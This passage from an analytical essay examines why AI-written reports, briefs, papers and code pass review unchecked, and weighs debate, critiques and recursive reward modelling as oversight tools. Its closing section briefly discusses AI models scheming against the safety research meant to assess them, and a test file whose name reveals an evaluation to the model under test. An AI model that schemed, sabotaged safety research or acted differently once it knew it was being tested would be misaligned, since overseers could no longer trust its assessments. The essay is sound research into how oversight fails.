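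DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review and gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group examined 494 leaked reports and says 493 were nearly identical, down to the grammatical mistakes. Delve disputes the allegations. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that customers can choose their auditors and that the firms in its network are widely used.

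DeepDelver's account is one-sided, but part of it counts against its own members. One customer admits the company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because correcting them would have taken a week. The company knew the policies would mislead any client, auditor or investor it sent them to. The customer also says Delve's system published a web page presenting the company as fully secure before the company had done any of the work, and that this page helped the company close deals.

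If the reports were as alike as DeepDelver says, anyone comparing two of them could have seen it in minutes, but a buyer normally receives only its own supplier's report. The similarity came to light after December 2025, when customers received an email with links to hundreds of reports from a spreadsheet that Delve had left public. Few buyers had a strong reason to look harder, since a purchasing department mostly needs a report on file. Delve says in its defence that customers are free to choose their auditor, but the same freedom made auditors in Gujarat lenient before the experiment there removed it.

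AI seems to have played little part. Delve advertised an "AI-native" product, but its critics describe a set of templates with a chatbot attached, and the templates evidently satisfied buyers. A language model could have made this kind of paperwork harder to expose by wording each of the 494 reports differently, so that even a reader with the whole collection would find no repeated mistakes.

### Who found the faults

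| Document | First issued | Faults became public | Who raised them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian welfare report | July 2025 | August 2025 | A law researcher who knew a supposed author's work |
| Newfoundland and Labrador health report | May 2025 | November 2025 | A local news outlet |
| Wellington staffing report | November 2025 | Benchmark: same day. Data errors: by September 2026 | The union; later, council papers |
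| KPMG paper on AI agents | October 2025 | June 2026 | An AI-detection company and a newspaper |
| PwC papers | 2024 to 2026 | July 2026 | The press |
| SOC 2 reports arranged by Delve (disputed) | Various dates | March 2026 | Customers, after a leak |

Wellington is the only case in which the organisation that bought the document described the document's faults. In the other cases, the critics had no formal role in approving it, and most had their own reasons to check it. Rudge recognised a colleague's name, the union was defending jobs, GPTZero had a product to sell, and journalists wanted a story.

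Documents without such readers rarely cause a scandal. Deloitte, KPMG and PwC are famous, and governments paid large sums for two of these reports and published them in full. An invented reference in a small firm's internal plan would interest nobody outside the firm.

The cases also over-represent documents with fake references and under-represent those with real references and bad advice. In four of the six, critics relied heavily on false citations, which are unusually easy to prove. A journalist can show in an afternoon that a paper does not exist, but showing that a province needs a different number of nurses than its consultants recommend could take a year and would probably end in a disagreement between experts.

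### When an opponent reads the document

Lawyers also file documents with invented citations, but each side in a lawsuit has a reason to check what the other has cited. Looking up a precedent in a legal database takes minutes, and finding that it does not exist can discredit the opponent's whole argument. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief citing cases that a chatbot had made up. Courts have since issued a growing number of decisions on fabricated authorities, as Naito (2026) notes in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on limiting how much AI-assisted work reaches human reviewers.

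Legal filings produce many more known cases than consulting reports do because opponents catch the errors more often and judges then record them in public decisions. The difference doesn't show that lawyers are more careless than consultants. Errors in filings can still be caught late. Naito describes a case in which neither the lawyer who filed invented precedents nor the trial judge noticed they were invented. The judge relied on them in an order, which an appeal court later threw out.

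Disputes about money have a similar effect, because a government office that has to pay a disputed bill has far more reason to study the paperwork than one that only has to file it. In August 2026 a US appeals board found that a contractor might have used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute (Robles, 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*).

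### Fabricated references at research conferences

News reports depend on somebody happening to notice a fault, whereas researchers can search every paper from a conference. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, did this for all papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist. Most were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. More than 100 of the EMNLP 2025 papers had appeared in the main programme or its companion volume, the conference's two most selective parts.

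The problem seems smaller in research on computing education. For *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and classed only 30, in 14 papers, as fabricated. They counted a reference only when they could verify that details were invented, so they may have missed some. At SIGCSE, the main computing education conference in the study, fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One gave the title and venue of a real paper, but every author was wrong and the page number was impossible. A reader who searched for the title would have found the real paper and might not have checked further.

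About one in twenty papers accepted at two other leading conferences in 2025, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, had at least two references that were probably fabricated, according to research that Naito cites.

All these papers had passed peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a conference accepts it. Counting them doesn't show how many papers with false references the reviewers rejected, so the count can't tell us what share of such papers reviewers catch. A false reference also doesn't prove that a paper's results are wrong, since an author may have run a careful experiment and let AI tidy the bibliography. Reviewers who have a few hours for each paper may reasonably spend them on the experiment. But a computer can look up references quickly, and until recently most conferences evidently saw no need for such a check.

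Reviewers also use AI. Naito reports that an estimated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. Such estimates depend on AI-text detectors, and Naito also cites research in which widely used detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English writers. An AI-written review may catch errors that a tired person would miss, and automated reviewers caught many of the errors Litvak planted in psychology papers. But the person whose name is on the review is supposed to have judged the paper. If authors and reviewers both leave the reading to AI, a paper can enter the scientific record without anyone considering whether its references exist.

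### A survey of people who received poor AI work

Most AI-written documents stay inside the organization that produced them. To study these, researchers from Stanford University and BetterUp, a coaching company, surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025. They asked about "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance. Respondents saw only the definition. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 40% said they had received some in the previous month, and they spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance. Of those who used AI at work, 18% admitted sending AI-generated content that was unhelpful, low-effort or poor.

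The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per person, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% of staff who receive such work, since 10,000 × 0.4 × $186 × 12 is about $8.9 million. If it applied to all staff, the total would be about $22 million. Both estimates rely on people's memories of how long they spent on documents that annoyed them, and those memories may be inaccurate.

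BetterUp also has an interest in the result. Its web page on the findings, *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, promotes the company's platform. The survey includes no comparison with poor work that people wrote themselves, which was already common before AI. Respondents also had to guess whether AI had written a document, and someone who reads a vague memo may now blame AI by default.

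These problems could make the figures too high, but the figures could also be far too low, because recipients have to notice that a document lacks substance before they can report it. They usually notice when they need the content for their own work and have to redo it, which presumably accounts for the two hours. If they file the document, forward it or believe it, it doesn't get counted. The survey therefore measures how often poor AI work reaches somebody who needs it to be good. In an office where nobody uses the monthly reports, staff could report very little workslop even if many of those reports were workslop.

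### Code changes at a software company

Software is a useful comparison because people usually notice when a program does not work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

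Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. He and colleagues attribute an increase of roughly 50% to AI, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same months, though the company did not assign the tools at random. The pull requests also became larger, which is evidence that developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target.

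Human review did not keep up. The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, even though review seemed to be becoming more ceremonial. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature within two weeks of an AI-authored change.

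There are several possible explanations for this. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The human comments may never have prevented many faults, in which case the older reviews were partly ceremonial too. Or reverts may be too crude a measure, since developers undo a change only after somebody notices a serious problem with it. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than changes overall, but without records of which bugs were fixed, nobody can tell whether AI had introduced them. The researchers conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

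That is still better evidence than exists for any of the consulting reports. Customers used the company's software every day, and some serious faults would have stopped it from working. A plan or strategy paper gets no such test until somebody carries it out.

Review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, AI-assisted changes received 36% as many review comments per thousand lines as changes had in early 2024, and other changes received 46% as many. The decline for other changes suggests that reviewers had less time for everything, although some of those changes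 may contain undetected AI-written code. Counting only how many changes were reviewed would have missed most of this decline in comments.

### Faults that nobody reports

All of this evidence depends on detection. Naito expresses the problem with three quantities: the number of documents V, the share p that contain an error, and the chance d that somebody detects it. The institution sees V × p × d errors, while V × p × (1 − d) go unnoticed. Suppose that one document in ten contains a serious error:

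| | Documents | Chance of detection | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI drafting | 1,000 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Twice as many documents, half as much attention to each | 2,000 | 25% | 50 | 150 |
| Nobody reads them | 2,000 | 0% | 0 | 200 |

In the second row, three times as many errors get through, but the number of known errors has not changed, so managers would see no sign of trouble. In the third row, there are no known errors.

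Naito expects detection to fall when reviewers have too much to read, and some evidence from before language models supports this. Patent examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. Research that Naito cites found that they then searched less and granted more patents, and that the patents were less likely to be valid. More reviewers or better tools would help with overload, but they would do little where detection is low because nobody wants the answer, as with the warehouse plan.

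The number of scandals in a genre is a poor measure of how much bad work it contains. Court filings have produced many because opponents read them. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five occasions by June 2026 on which AI errors had embarrassed governments, and these too came to light only because a reader cared. Emergency plans, risk assessments and routine progress reports have rarely made the news. That may be because AI writes them well, or because people still write most of them with care. But if nobody compares them with the facts, bad ones would not cause scandals either, so the lack of scandals is not evidence that they are good.

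Surveys have the same weakness, and so, to a lesser degree, do records of reverted code. Laboratory detection rates don't show how often people check documents in practice, because participants in experiments have agreed to look. It is safer to infer that when faults in some kind of document come out, at least one person was reading. A firm that now publishes papers on AI can expect more readers to check its footnotes than KPMG could in 2025.

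The direct way to assess documents that nobody reads is to check a random sample against the facts. A county could choose 50 approved emergency plans at random, visit the sites and call the phone numbers listed. If all 50 plans were sound, the county could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of its plans were unsound. Ten years without a complaint would not support such an estimate, because most of the plans would never have been used.

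## Which tasks are most exposed

Even without a random sample of documents, the circumstances of a review offer some idea of what will get through it. Call a task exposed if well-formed but unsound work is likely to pass because nobody involved in the review needs to know that it is unsound. Five questions help to identify such tasks:

1. Does anyone act on the content?
2. Does reality or an opponent answer back, and how soon?
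3. Does the evaluator lose if unsound work passes?
4. Does a template define what counts as adequate?
5. Would finding a fault embarrass the evaluator's own institution?

Exposure should be low when people use the content, errors show up quickly and the evaluator suffers the consequences. It should be high when work can get approved just by matching a template, or when rejecting it would make the people who reject it look bad.

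### Where the questions come from

People often discover that a document is bad when they have to use it, as many recipients of poor AI-generated work probably did. But this only happens if somebody relies on what the document claims, not just on its existence. A false claim in a business plan could go unnoticed even by venture capitalists, who seem to have relied on other sources.

Tasks are more exposed when mistakes take years to surface, because a reviewer has little reason to worry about them and may have changed jobs by then. A mistake in a program can show up minutes after someone runs it, but the design flaws that destroyed the Nimrod had been in the aircraft for 17 to 37 years. An opponent can challenge work long before its results are known. It might have taken years to see in practice whether Wellington's staffing report was right, but the union attacked its benchmark the day it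 came out.

The strongest evidence is about what the evaluator stands to lose. In Gujarat, the same audit firms were stricter at plants that could not choose their auditor and where accuracy affected the auditor's pay.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model the same choice for a worker who gives a task to AI and decides how hard to check the result. In simplified form, the worker's net gain from checking is

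(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance the check finds the error) × (what the worker gains by putting it right) − (cost of checking)

The gain from correcting an error is counted after subtracting the effort of redoing the work. The expression leaves out the institution's loss, so a worker can sensibly skip a check that the institution badly needs.

Suppose one emergency plan in five is faulty and an hour-long site visit reveals the fault 90% of the time. The visit is worthwhile to an officer only if he values correcting a faulty plan at more than 1 / (0.2 × 0.9), or about 5.6 hours of his time. An officer who gains nothing from the correction will never go, however much a fire would harm the workers. If better AI reduces faulty plans to one in fifty, the threshold rises to about 56 hours. Better AI can therefore lead to less checking, which makes the remaining errors more likely to pass.

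Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in someone's ability to check can abruptly switch them from checking to not checking. Their mathematical model assumes people weigh pros and cons correctly, whereas real reviewers may check because of habit or pride. But the model explains how careful review could disappear from an office without anyone becoming lazier.

Templates matter because they give reviewers who don't need the truth something to check. In the training experiments, rubrics that mostly rewarded answers for what they included made the answers longer and less accurate. Developers are building similar checks for company documents. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that extracted rules from 115 company guideline documents and used them to generate 812 new documents. A second language model scored the new documents against a fixed rubric, giving them 82.4% for following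 the required structure and 81.0% for suiting their audience. The system approved 54.2% automatically, sent 42.8% to a person and rejected 3.0%. It also measured how many of the source rules each document covered, so it checked more than form, but the approval rate doesn't measure how many approved documents were right.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* predicts that senior staff will take on a new burden of making sure that machine-written text has the formality and structure expected in its genre. A template can help a careful reviewer, but it makes a task more exposed when approval requires only that the text match the template.

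The evidence is weakest for embarrassment as a motive. Meyer and Rowan observed that the US federal government evaluated other authorities' social programmes more readily than its own. Finding fault with one's own work can be embarrassing. A funder that rejects a progress report may have to explain why it chose the project, and a county that finds a fault in this year's plan may have approved the same fault last year. But none of the experiments isolated this motive, and Wellington's council published the faults in a report that its own chief executive had commissioned.

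### Ten tasks

The table applies the questions to ten tasks. Each row covers a task in one particular setting, because the answers depend on who reviews the work and why.

| Task and setting | Does anyone act on the content? | Does reality or an opponent answer back? | Does the evaluator lose if it is unsound? | Does a template define adequacy? | Would a fault embarrass the evaluator's institution? | Predicted exposure |
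|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan, before a company's board | Partly | After years, and ambiguously | Seldom | Partly | Yes | High |
| Emergency plan, filed with a county | Only in an emergency | Perhaps never | No | Yes | A little | High |
| Security-compliance narrative, sent to a purchasing department | Rarely | Usually only after a breach | Seldom | Yes | A little | High |
| Impact assessment, approved by the agency promoting the project | Sometimes | After years, or sooner if opponents sue | Seldom | Yes | Yes | High unless contested |
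| Progress report, sent to a funder | Sometimes | At the project's deadline | Seldom | Mostly | Yes | High |
| Court brief, in a contested case | Yes | Often within weeks | The opponent does | Partly | No | Mixed |
| Code with tests, in a product people use daily | Yes | Within minutes or weeks | Usually | Partly | A little | Low |
| Tax return, sent to a tax authority | Yes | Within months, if others report the same income | Yes, in revenue | Partly | No | Low for wages, mixed for other income |
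| Clinical note, for the next doctor to use | Yes | Within hours or months | Partly | Partly | Sometimes | Mixed |
| AI safety assessment, by the system's developer | Yes | Within weeks or years, if at all | Yes, but delay is costly too | Partly | Yes | Mixed |

The ratings in the last column are predictions. The answers are judgements about typical cases, and a reader who knows one of these fields may well disagree with some of them. The evidence also doesn't show how to weight the questions. The ratings give most weight to the evaluator's own loss, because that has experimental support, and treat templates and embarrassment as factors that make a bad situation worse.

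The ratings concern only how far the people involved need the answer, so a low one doesn't mean that few errors get through.

### Three of the tasks in detail

A security-compliance narrative is a company's written account of how it protects data, which customers often request before they buy. The purchasing department needs the narrative on file before it can sign the contract, but nobody there will use it to configure a firewall. If a breach follows two years later, investigators will probably examine the supplier's systems before the buyer who accepted the narrative. The narrative usually has to cover a standard list of headings, and rejecting it would delay a purchase that the buyer's colleagues want. All five answers suggest that this task is exposed.

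Such documents can differ greatly from what a close inspection finds. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) tested software that checks AI systems against the technical requirements of the EU's AI Act, mainly by comparing it with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers at two companies' deployments. The software found failures that the paper describes as reproducing the audit's findings. Even a careful buyer would not have learned about these failures from the documentation the teams already kept. However, two deployments are very few, and the documentation was not designed to enforce compliance.

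Code that people run every day is at the other extreme. Running it tests it whether or not a colleague approved it, and a program that cannot start fails however good its comments are. The reviewer's own team often has to fix whatever breaks. This may be why developers at the software company where human review declined did not undo a larger share of changes than before.

The prediction covers only faults that use or testing would reveal. Tests can miss many faults, as the experiment with AI-written programs showed. If AI writes both the program and its tests, and nobody uses the program, passing the tests is just another formality. Working code can also contain unnoticed security holes, and its comments may be wrong for years without affecting how it runs.

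Court briefs are harder to classify, even though the opposing lawyer has reason to check them. In a New York trademark case described in the New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage*, opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations. An Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that had discovered fake citations in their filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar who keeps a database of such cases, had recorded 1,398 by May 2026.

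Opposing lawyers also miss fake citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a custody dispute over a pet dog in which one side's lawyer cited two non-existent cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer replied without noticing, then cited the same cases in a draft order, which the trial court adopted. When her client appealed, the appeal court agreed that the trial court had relied on fake cases but refused to help him because his own lawyer had put them in the order.

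Some litigants have nobody to check citations for them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that people without lawyers usually cannot search commercial legal databases. A ruling by a judge or arbitrator may also go unchecked until somebody challenges it. Charlotin's database includes a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled for relying on non-existent authorities. Exposure is probably low in a hard-fought case between well-funded firms, and much higher when the other side is absent, poor or overworked.

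### Is difficulty a better explanation?

According to a rival account, work escapes scrutiny only because it is hard to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the reasoning. Computing power and accumulated knowledge make output cheaper, while slow feedback and scarce expertise keep checking expensive. People can then produce more and more work that they cannot afford to verify, even when they want to.

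Both accounts predict weak review of a strategic plan, which is hard to judge and which a board may not need to judge. Their predictions differ for errors that are easy to find. Reviewers would rarely miss such errors if difficulty were the only obstacle, but if demand also matters, they would miss them wherever nobody needs the answer.

False citations are a useful test of review because a reader can often look one up in a minute. Yet they passed paid and official review in the government reports from Australia and Canada, and they also pass peer review. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in the Lancet that found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations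 that GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, although authors may have added some of the citations in later revisions.

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports usable answers from 94 researchers. Of the reviewers among them, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly. If reviewers know how to do this check but skip it, difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

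The rival account still explains a good deal. A reviewer can check one citation in a minute but doesn't know which one to check, and checking all the citations in a paper with 50 references would take most of an hour. Showing that a source doesn't exist also takes longer than finding one that does. Xu and colleagues ran software over 2.2 million citations and had to examine 2,530 doubtful ones by hand, which took sixteen people about a month. That is roughly an hour per citation if they worked on nothing else, and only 739 turned out to be invalid. Most citations are much easier to check, since these were the ones the software could not settle, but a minute each is the best case.

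Haste has a similar effect. Naito expresses it as a limit on capacity: careful review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of documents, L the hours each one needs and C the hours available. An officer with 1,000 hours a year for 600 plans that need two hours each can properly review at most five-sixths of them, however much he cares. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases in which lawyers' filings contained suspected AI errors. About 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers, and she suggests that heavy workloads and thin support contributed. Small practices also dominate the profession, however, so the figure does not show that they make these errors more often than large firms do.

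Trust in a well-known firm could also explain some of the failures. An official who has read ten sound reports from Deloitte may reasonably expect the eleventh to be sound. In the expression for the gain from checking, trust lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of an error, and haste raises the burden of looking for one. Either can lead a reader who cares about the truth to skip checking.

Some reviewers may well want to know whether citations are correct, but with less work. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 70.2% of respondents strongly supported automated checks for citation errors. If they would use such a tool, their reviews are not ceremonial. But respondents can support a tool in a survey without having to act on its results, which would mean rejecting colleagues' papers.

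More time might help, since patent examiners with fewer hours per application granted weaker patents, but it may not be enough. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) reports that examiners of drug patents used cut-and-paste rejections, and warns against assuming that more time alone would make them more thorough.

The false citations therefore show that difficulty is not the only cause. To find out how much of the rest comes from low demand and how much from haste or trust, someone would have to vary these causes separately.

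### The same document in different settings

The same document seems to be more exposed in some settings than in others. For example, an examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent, and the file may then attract no attention for years. But if the owner sues a competitor, the competitor has a strong reason to search for earlier inventions that the examiner missed. Baharad and Parchomovsky (2025) note that courts invalidate roughly half of litigated patents, all of which had passed examination.

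That doesn't mean that half of all patents are bad, since people presumably go to court over doubtful patents more often than over clear ones. A court can also spend much more time on each patent than the patent office can. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* provides more telling evidence. Among drug patents that ended up in court, those that survived had looked little different at the patent office from those that did not, so the examination gave few signs of which patents would hold up once someone stood to lose by them.

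This arrangement may be sensible. Lemley argues in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* that very few patents are litigated or licensed, so society would do better to examine those few closely in court than to examine every application thoroughly. Wasserman and Frakes (2019) reopened the question in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*. Lemley's argument depends on someone reviewing the work later, when it matters. A competitor can review a patent before paying for it, but it may be that nobody reads an emergency plan carefully until there is an emergency, such as a fire.

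Exposure can differ even within one document. Danish employers report wages to the tax authority, so an official can compare the figure on a tax return with another record. For some other kinds of income, the official has only the taxpayer's word. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, a study by Henrik Kleven and colleagues, found that Danes failed to report about 0.3% of income that others also reported and 37% of income that only they reported. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, self-reported income made up about 5% of total income but 87% of the evasion auditors detected.

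These rates measure taxpayers' accuracy, not how well officials review returns, and people with different kinds of income may differ in honesty. But Kleven and colleagues also sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers, and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income. The IRS, the US tax authority, finds a similar pattern, with higher compliance when a third party reports the income and higher still when the payer also withholds the tax.

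Tax returns also show that even motivated reviewers can miss errors that are hard to find. The IRS adjusts the results of its research audits for errors that examiners missed. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024), this adjustment raises estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If that is right, examiners who were looking for errors found only about half of the missing tax.

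Courts are now giving lawyers a financial reason to check the citations in each other's briefs. ABA Journal describes a California decision from September 2025 that fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not reported them. The genre and the difficulty of checking have not changed, so if more lawyers start to find false citations, the risk of losing money will be a likely reason.

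### A test that could refute the prediction

An experiment could plant errors in documents from several settings and count how many the usual reviewers find, provided the errors were equally easy to find in each setting. Liu and colleagues offer a partial model. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI text was unlikely, and put false citations into half of them. The errors ranged from cases that don't exist to real cases with misstated conclusions. When they invented a citation, they changed every mention of it so that a checker could not find the error just by noticing a contradiction.

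They also found that errors that look similar can differ greatly in how hard they are to find. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of all planted errors but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct, so the experiment should include unaltered documents and count false alarms.

To equalise difficulty, researchers could first pay people with the relevant training to find the errors in the altered documents. They would keep only errors that at least 90% of these people found within ten minutes, such as a dead telephone number or a reference to a report that doesn't exist. The documents would then go through ordinary review, and the researchers would correct them before anyone relied on them. No court would allow planted errors in live cases, so for briefs researchers would have to take a random sample of old filings,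 look for false citations of the same kind, and count how many the opposing lawyers had reported.

| Setting | What the reviewer has at stake | Predicted share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan, county office | Nothing | Under 10% |
| Security-compliance narrative, purchasing department | Very little | Under 10% |
| Progress report, funder that has already paid | Some embarrassment | 10–25% |
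| Progress report, funder that pays only for verified results | Money | Over 50% |
| Court brief, opposing lawyer | The case | Over 50% |

The figures are guesses, and their order matters more than their exact values. If difficulty is the only obstacle, reviewers should find close to 90% of the altered documents in every setting, because the people in the trial run did. About 60 altered documents per setting would usually be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 10% from one of 30%.

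Differences between the settings could still come from haste, since an opposing lawyer may spend longer on each page. The researchers should also vary time and stakes within one setting by randomly assigning county officers to four groups. One group would get an extra hour for each plan. Another would be told that inspectors would visit a fifth of the sites and that the results would count in the officers' own appraisals. A third would get both, and the fourth neither. If low demand is the main problem, the visits alone should raise detection from under 10% to at least 40%, and the extra hour alone should change it very little.

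The five questions would be a poor guide if county officers found nearly as many errors as opposing lawyers did, or if an extra hour helped as much as the threat of a visit. If the officers found 40% of errors and the lawyers found 60%, the order in the table would stay the same, but demand would matter much less than the ratings imply.

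## What this means for scalable oversight

Giving a county officer an extra hour per plan would make checking easier, while inspecting his work would give him a reason to check. Researchers on scalable oversight mostly try to make checking easier, by using AI to help people judge work that is too long or too technical to judge alone. They usually assume that those people want the right answer.

### How AI could help a reviewer

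In a debate, two AI systems argue for and against a claim in front of a judge, who may be a person or a trusted model. Suppose one system defends the warehouse plan and the other objects that an extension now covers the assembly point. If the defender disputes this, the judge can settle it with one recent photograph, without reading all forty pages. Debate should favour the honest side if false claims usually have a weak step, because the opponent earns a reward for finding it.

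A critique needs only one AI system, which lists the flaws it finds for a person to investigate. In recursive reward modelling, developers first train AI assistants on small tasks that people can judge well. People then use the assistants to judge parts of a harder task, and developers use those verdicts to train a more capable model, which can help with even harder tasks. For the warehouse, one assistant might compare the map with recent building permits while another checks that the plan covers every solvent on the site.

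### Why easier checking may not be enough

There is a simple argument that none of these methods can repair a ceremonial review:

1. Debate, critiques and recursive reward modelling make faults easier to find.
2. They do not change what the reviewer, or anyone the reviewer answers to, loses if unsound work passes.
3. Reviewers who lose nothing when unsound work passes will not use easier checking, or will not act on what it reveals.

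If all three premises hold, these methods can improve reviews where people are already looking for the truth, but they won't change the county office.

Experiments give some support to the claim that AI help makes faults easier to find. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which judges who watched a debate were right more often than judges who heard a single AI system argue for a randomly assigned answer. Judges also did better as the debaters became more capable. But most of these studies recorded only whether the verdict was right, not whether the judge had found the real flaw. An officer might correctly reject the warehouse plan, but because he dislikes the evacuation route, when the real flaw is the assembly point. The firm will then change the route and leave the assembly point where it is.

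To help researchers measure the difference, Recchia and colleagues assembled problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, along with flawed solutions whose errors experts had identified. One subset contains arguments that correctly judge a computer program right or wrong but give a faulty reason. So far the team has used the collection to test AI models, not human reviewers.

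The second premise, that these methods don't change what the reviewer stands to gain or lose, is mostly true by design. Debate is a partial exception, since the attacking system has an incentive to find faults and the county officer does not. The union that attacked Wellington's staffing report had a similar incentive, but it could take its objection to the press and the council's voters, whereas an AI debater can only present its objection to the judge, who may approve the plan anyway.

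The third premise is too strong, because few reviewers have nothing at stake. In the earlier example, an hour-long site visit was worthwhile to the officer only if he valued correcting a faulty plan at more than 5.6 hours of his time. If an AI tool did the same check in one minute, the threshold would fall to 5.6 minutes, and a little professional pride might be enough to make the check worthwhile.

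However, the trouble of acting on the result reduces that value. The officer would have to return the plan, explain why, and perhaps argue with the firm's manager. If that is more trouble than a correct plan is worth to him, even a perfect check that took no effort wouldn't be worth running. Making checks easier should therefore help reviewers who care a little, but not those who would rather not know. The false citations in published papers fit this account, since a quick check existed for years and many reviewers skipped it. But nobody has tested it by varying only the effort that checking takes.

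### Can cheap checking create demand?

A defender of scalable oversight can reply that easier checking also raises the stakes for reviewers, because it exposes those who ignore it. If a tool flags the dead emergency number and the officer approves the plan anyway, the warning is on record, and after a fire he could not plead that the fault was hard to find. Even an officer who never ran the tool would look negligent if running it took a minute.

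Outsiders can also run an easy check themselves. GPTZero examined all 45 citations in KPMG's paper on AI agents, although it had no part in approving the paper. A newspaper or a firefighters' union could run every emergency plan in a county through an automated checker and publish the failures. Officers who had never lost anything by approving a bad plan would then have a reason to care.

This reply is convincing where outsiders can get the document, check it against the facts, and impose consequences for errors. KPMG had published its paper, and anyone could look up the sources. Buyers of the security reports that Delve arranged normally saw only their own supplier's report, so the alleged copying stayed hidden until a leak. In the warehouse case, an outsider could call the night-time number but might need permission to see the assembly point.

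Organisations may also avoid the tool. A record of ignored warnings is useful to a prosecutor, so a cautious legal department might prefer not to have one. Or they may run the tool and merely file its output. Hill distinguishes evaluating a document from authorising action on it, and argues that more evaluation doesn't necessarily give the person who authorises better grounds for doing so. He cites a study in which nine leading AI models, used as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes on the tasks tested. A plan with nine AI approvals would therefore look far more thoroughly reviewed than it was.

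An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving some counties no checker, some a checker whose results only the officer sees, and some a checker whose results appear on a public website. If the private checker led officers to reject many more faulty plans, low demand was less of an obstacle than it seemed. If only the public checker did, the defenders would be right that exposure creates demand, but much of the effect would come from the publicity.

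### Safety research that people want to judge and cannot

AI safety research is a harder test for these methods, because the reviewers do want the answer. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan for developers to use each generation of AI to study whether the next one is safe. The process would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer would deploy the new model, which would then help assess its own successor.

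Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if every model is trying to help with the research rather than scheming to sabotage it. Much of the research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise and that people tend to misjudge. Training on human approval would therefore leave in the errors that reviewers miss, as it did with the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

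AI may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. In one of the paper's examples, an AI doing research names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. Some AI arguments may rest on concepts that people cannot follow. Because AI can produce research quickly, reviewers will have more of it to read and less time for each piece.

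Researchers in other fields make undetected errors too, but later work usually exposes them. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but physicists dropped the idea after experiments cast doubt on it and a better theory replaced it. A developer that releases a dangerous model because its assessment was wrong may not get the chance to correct the error.

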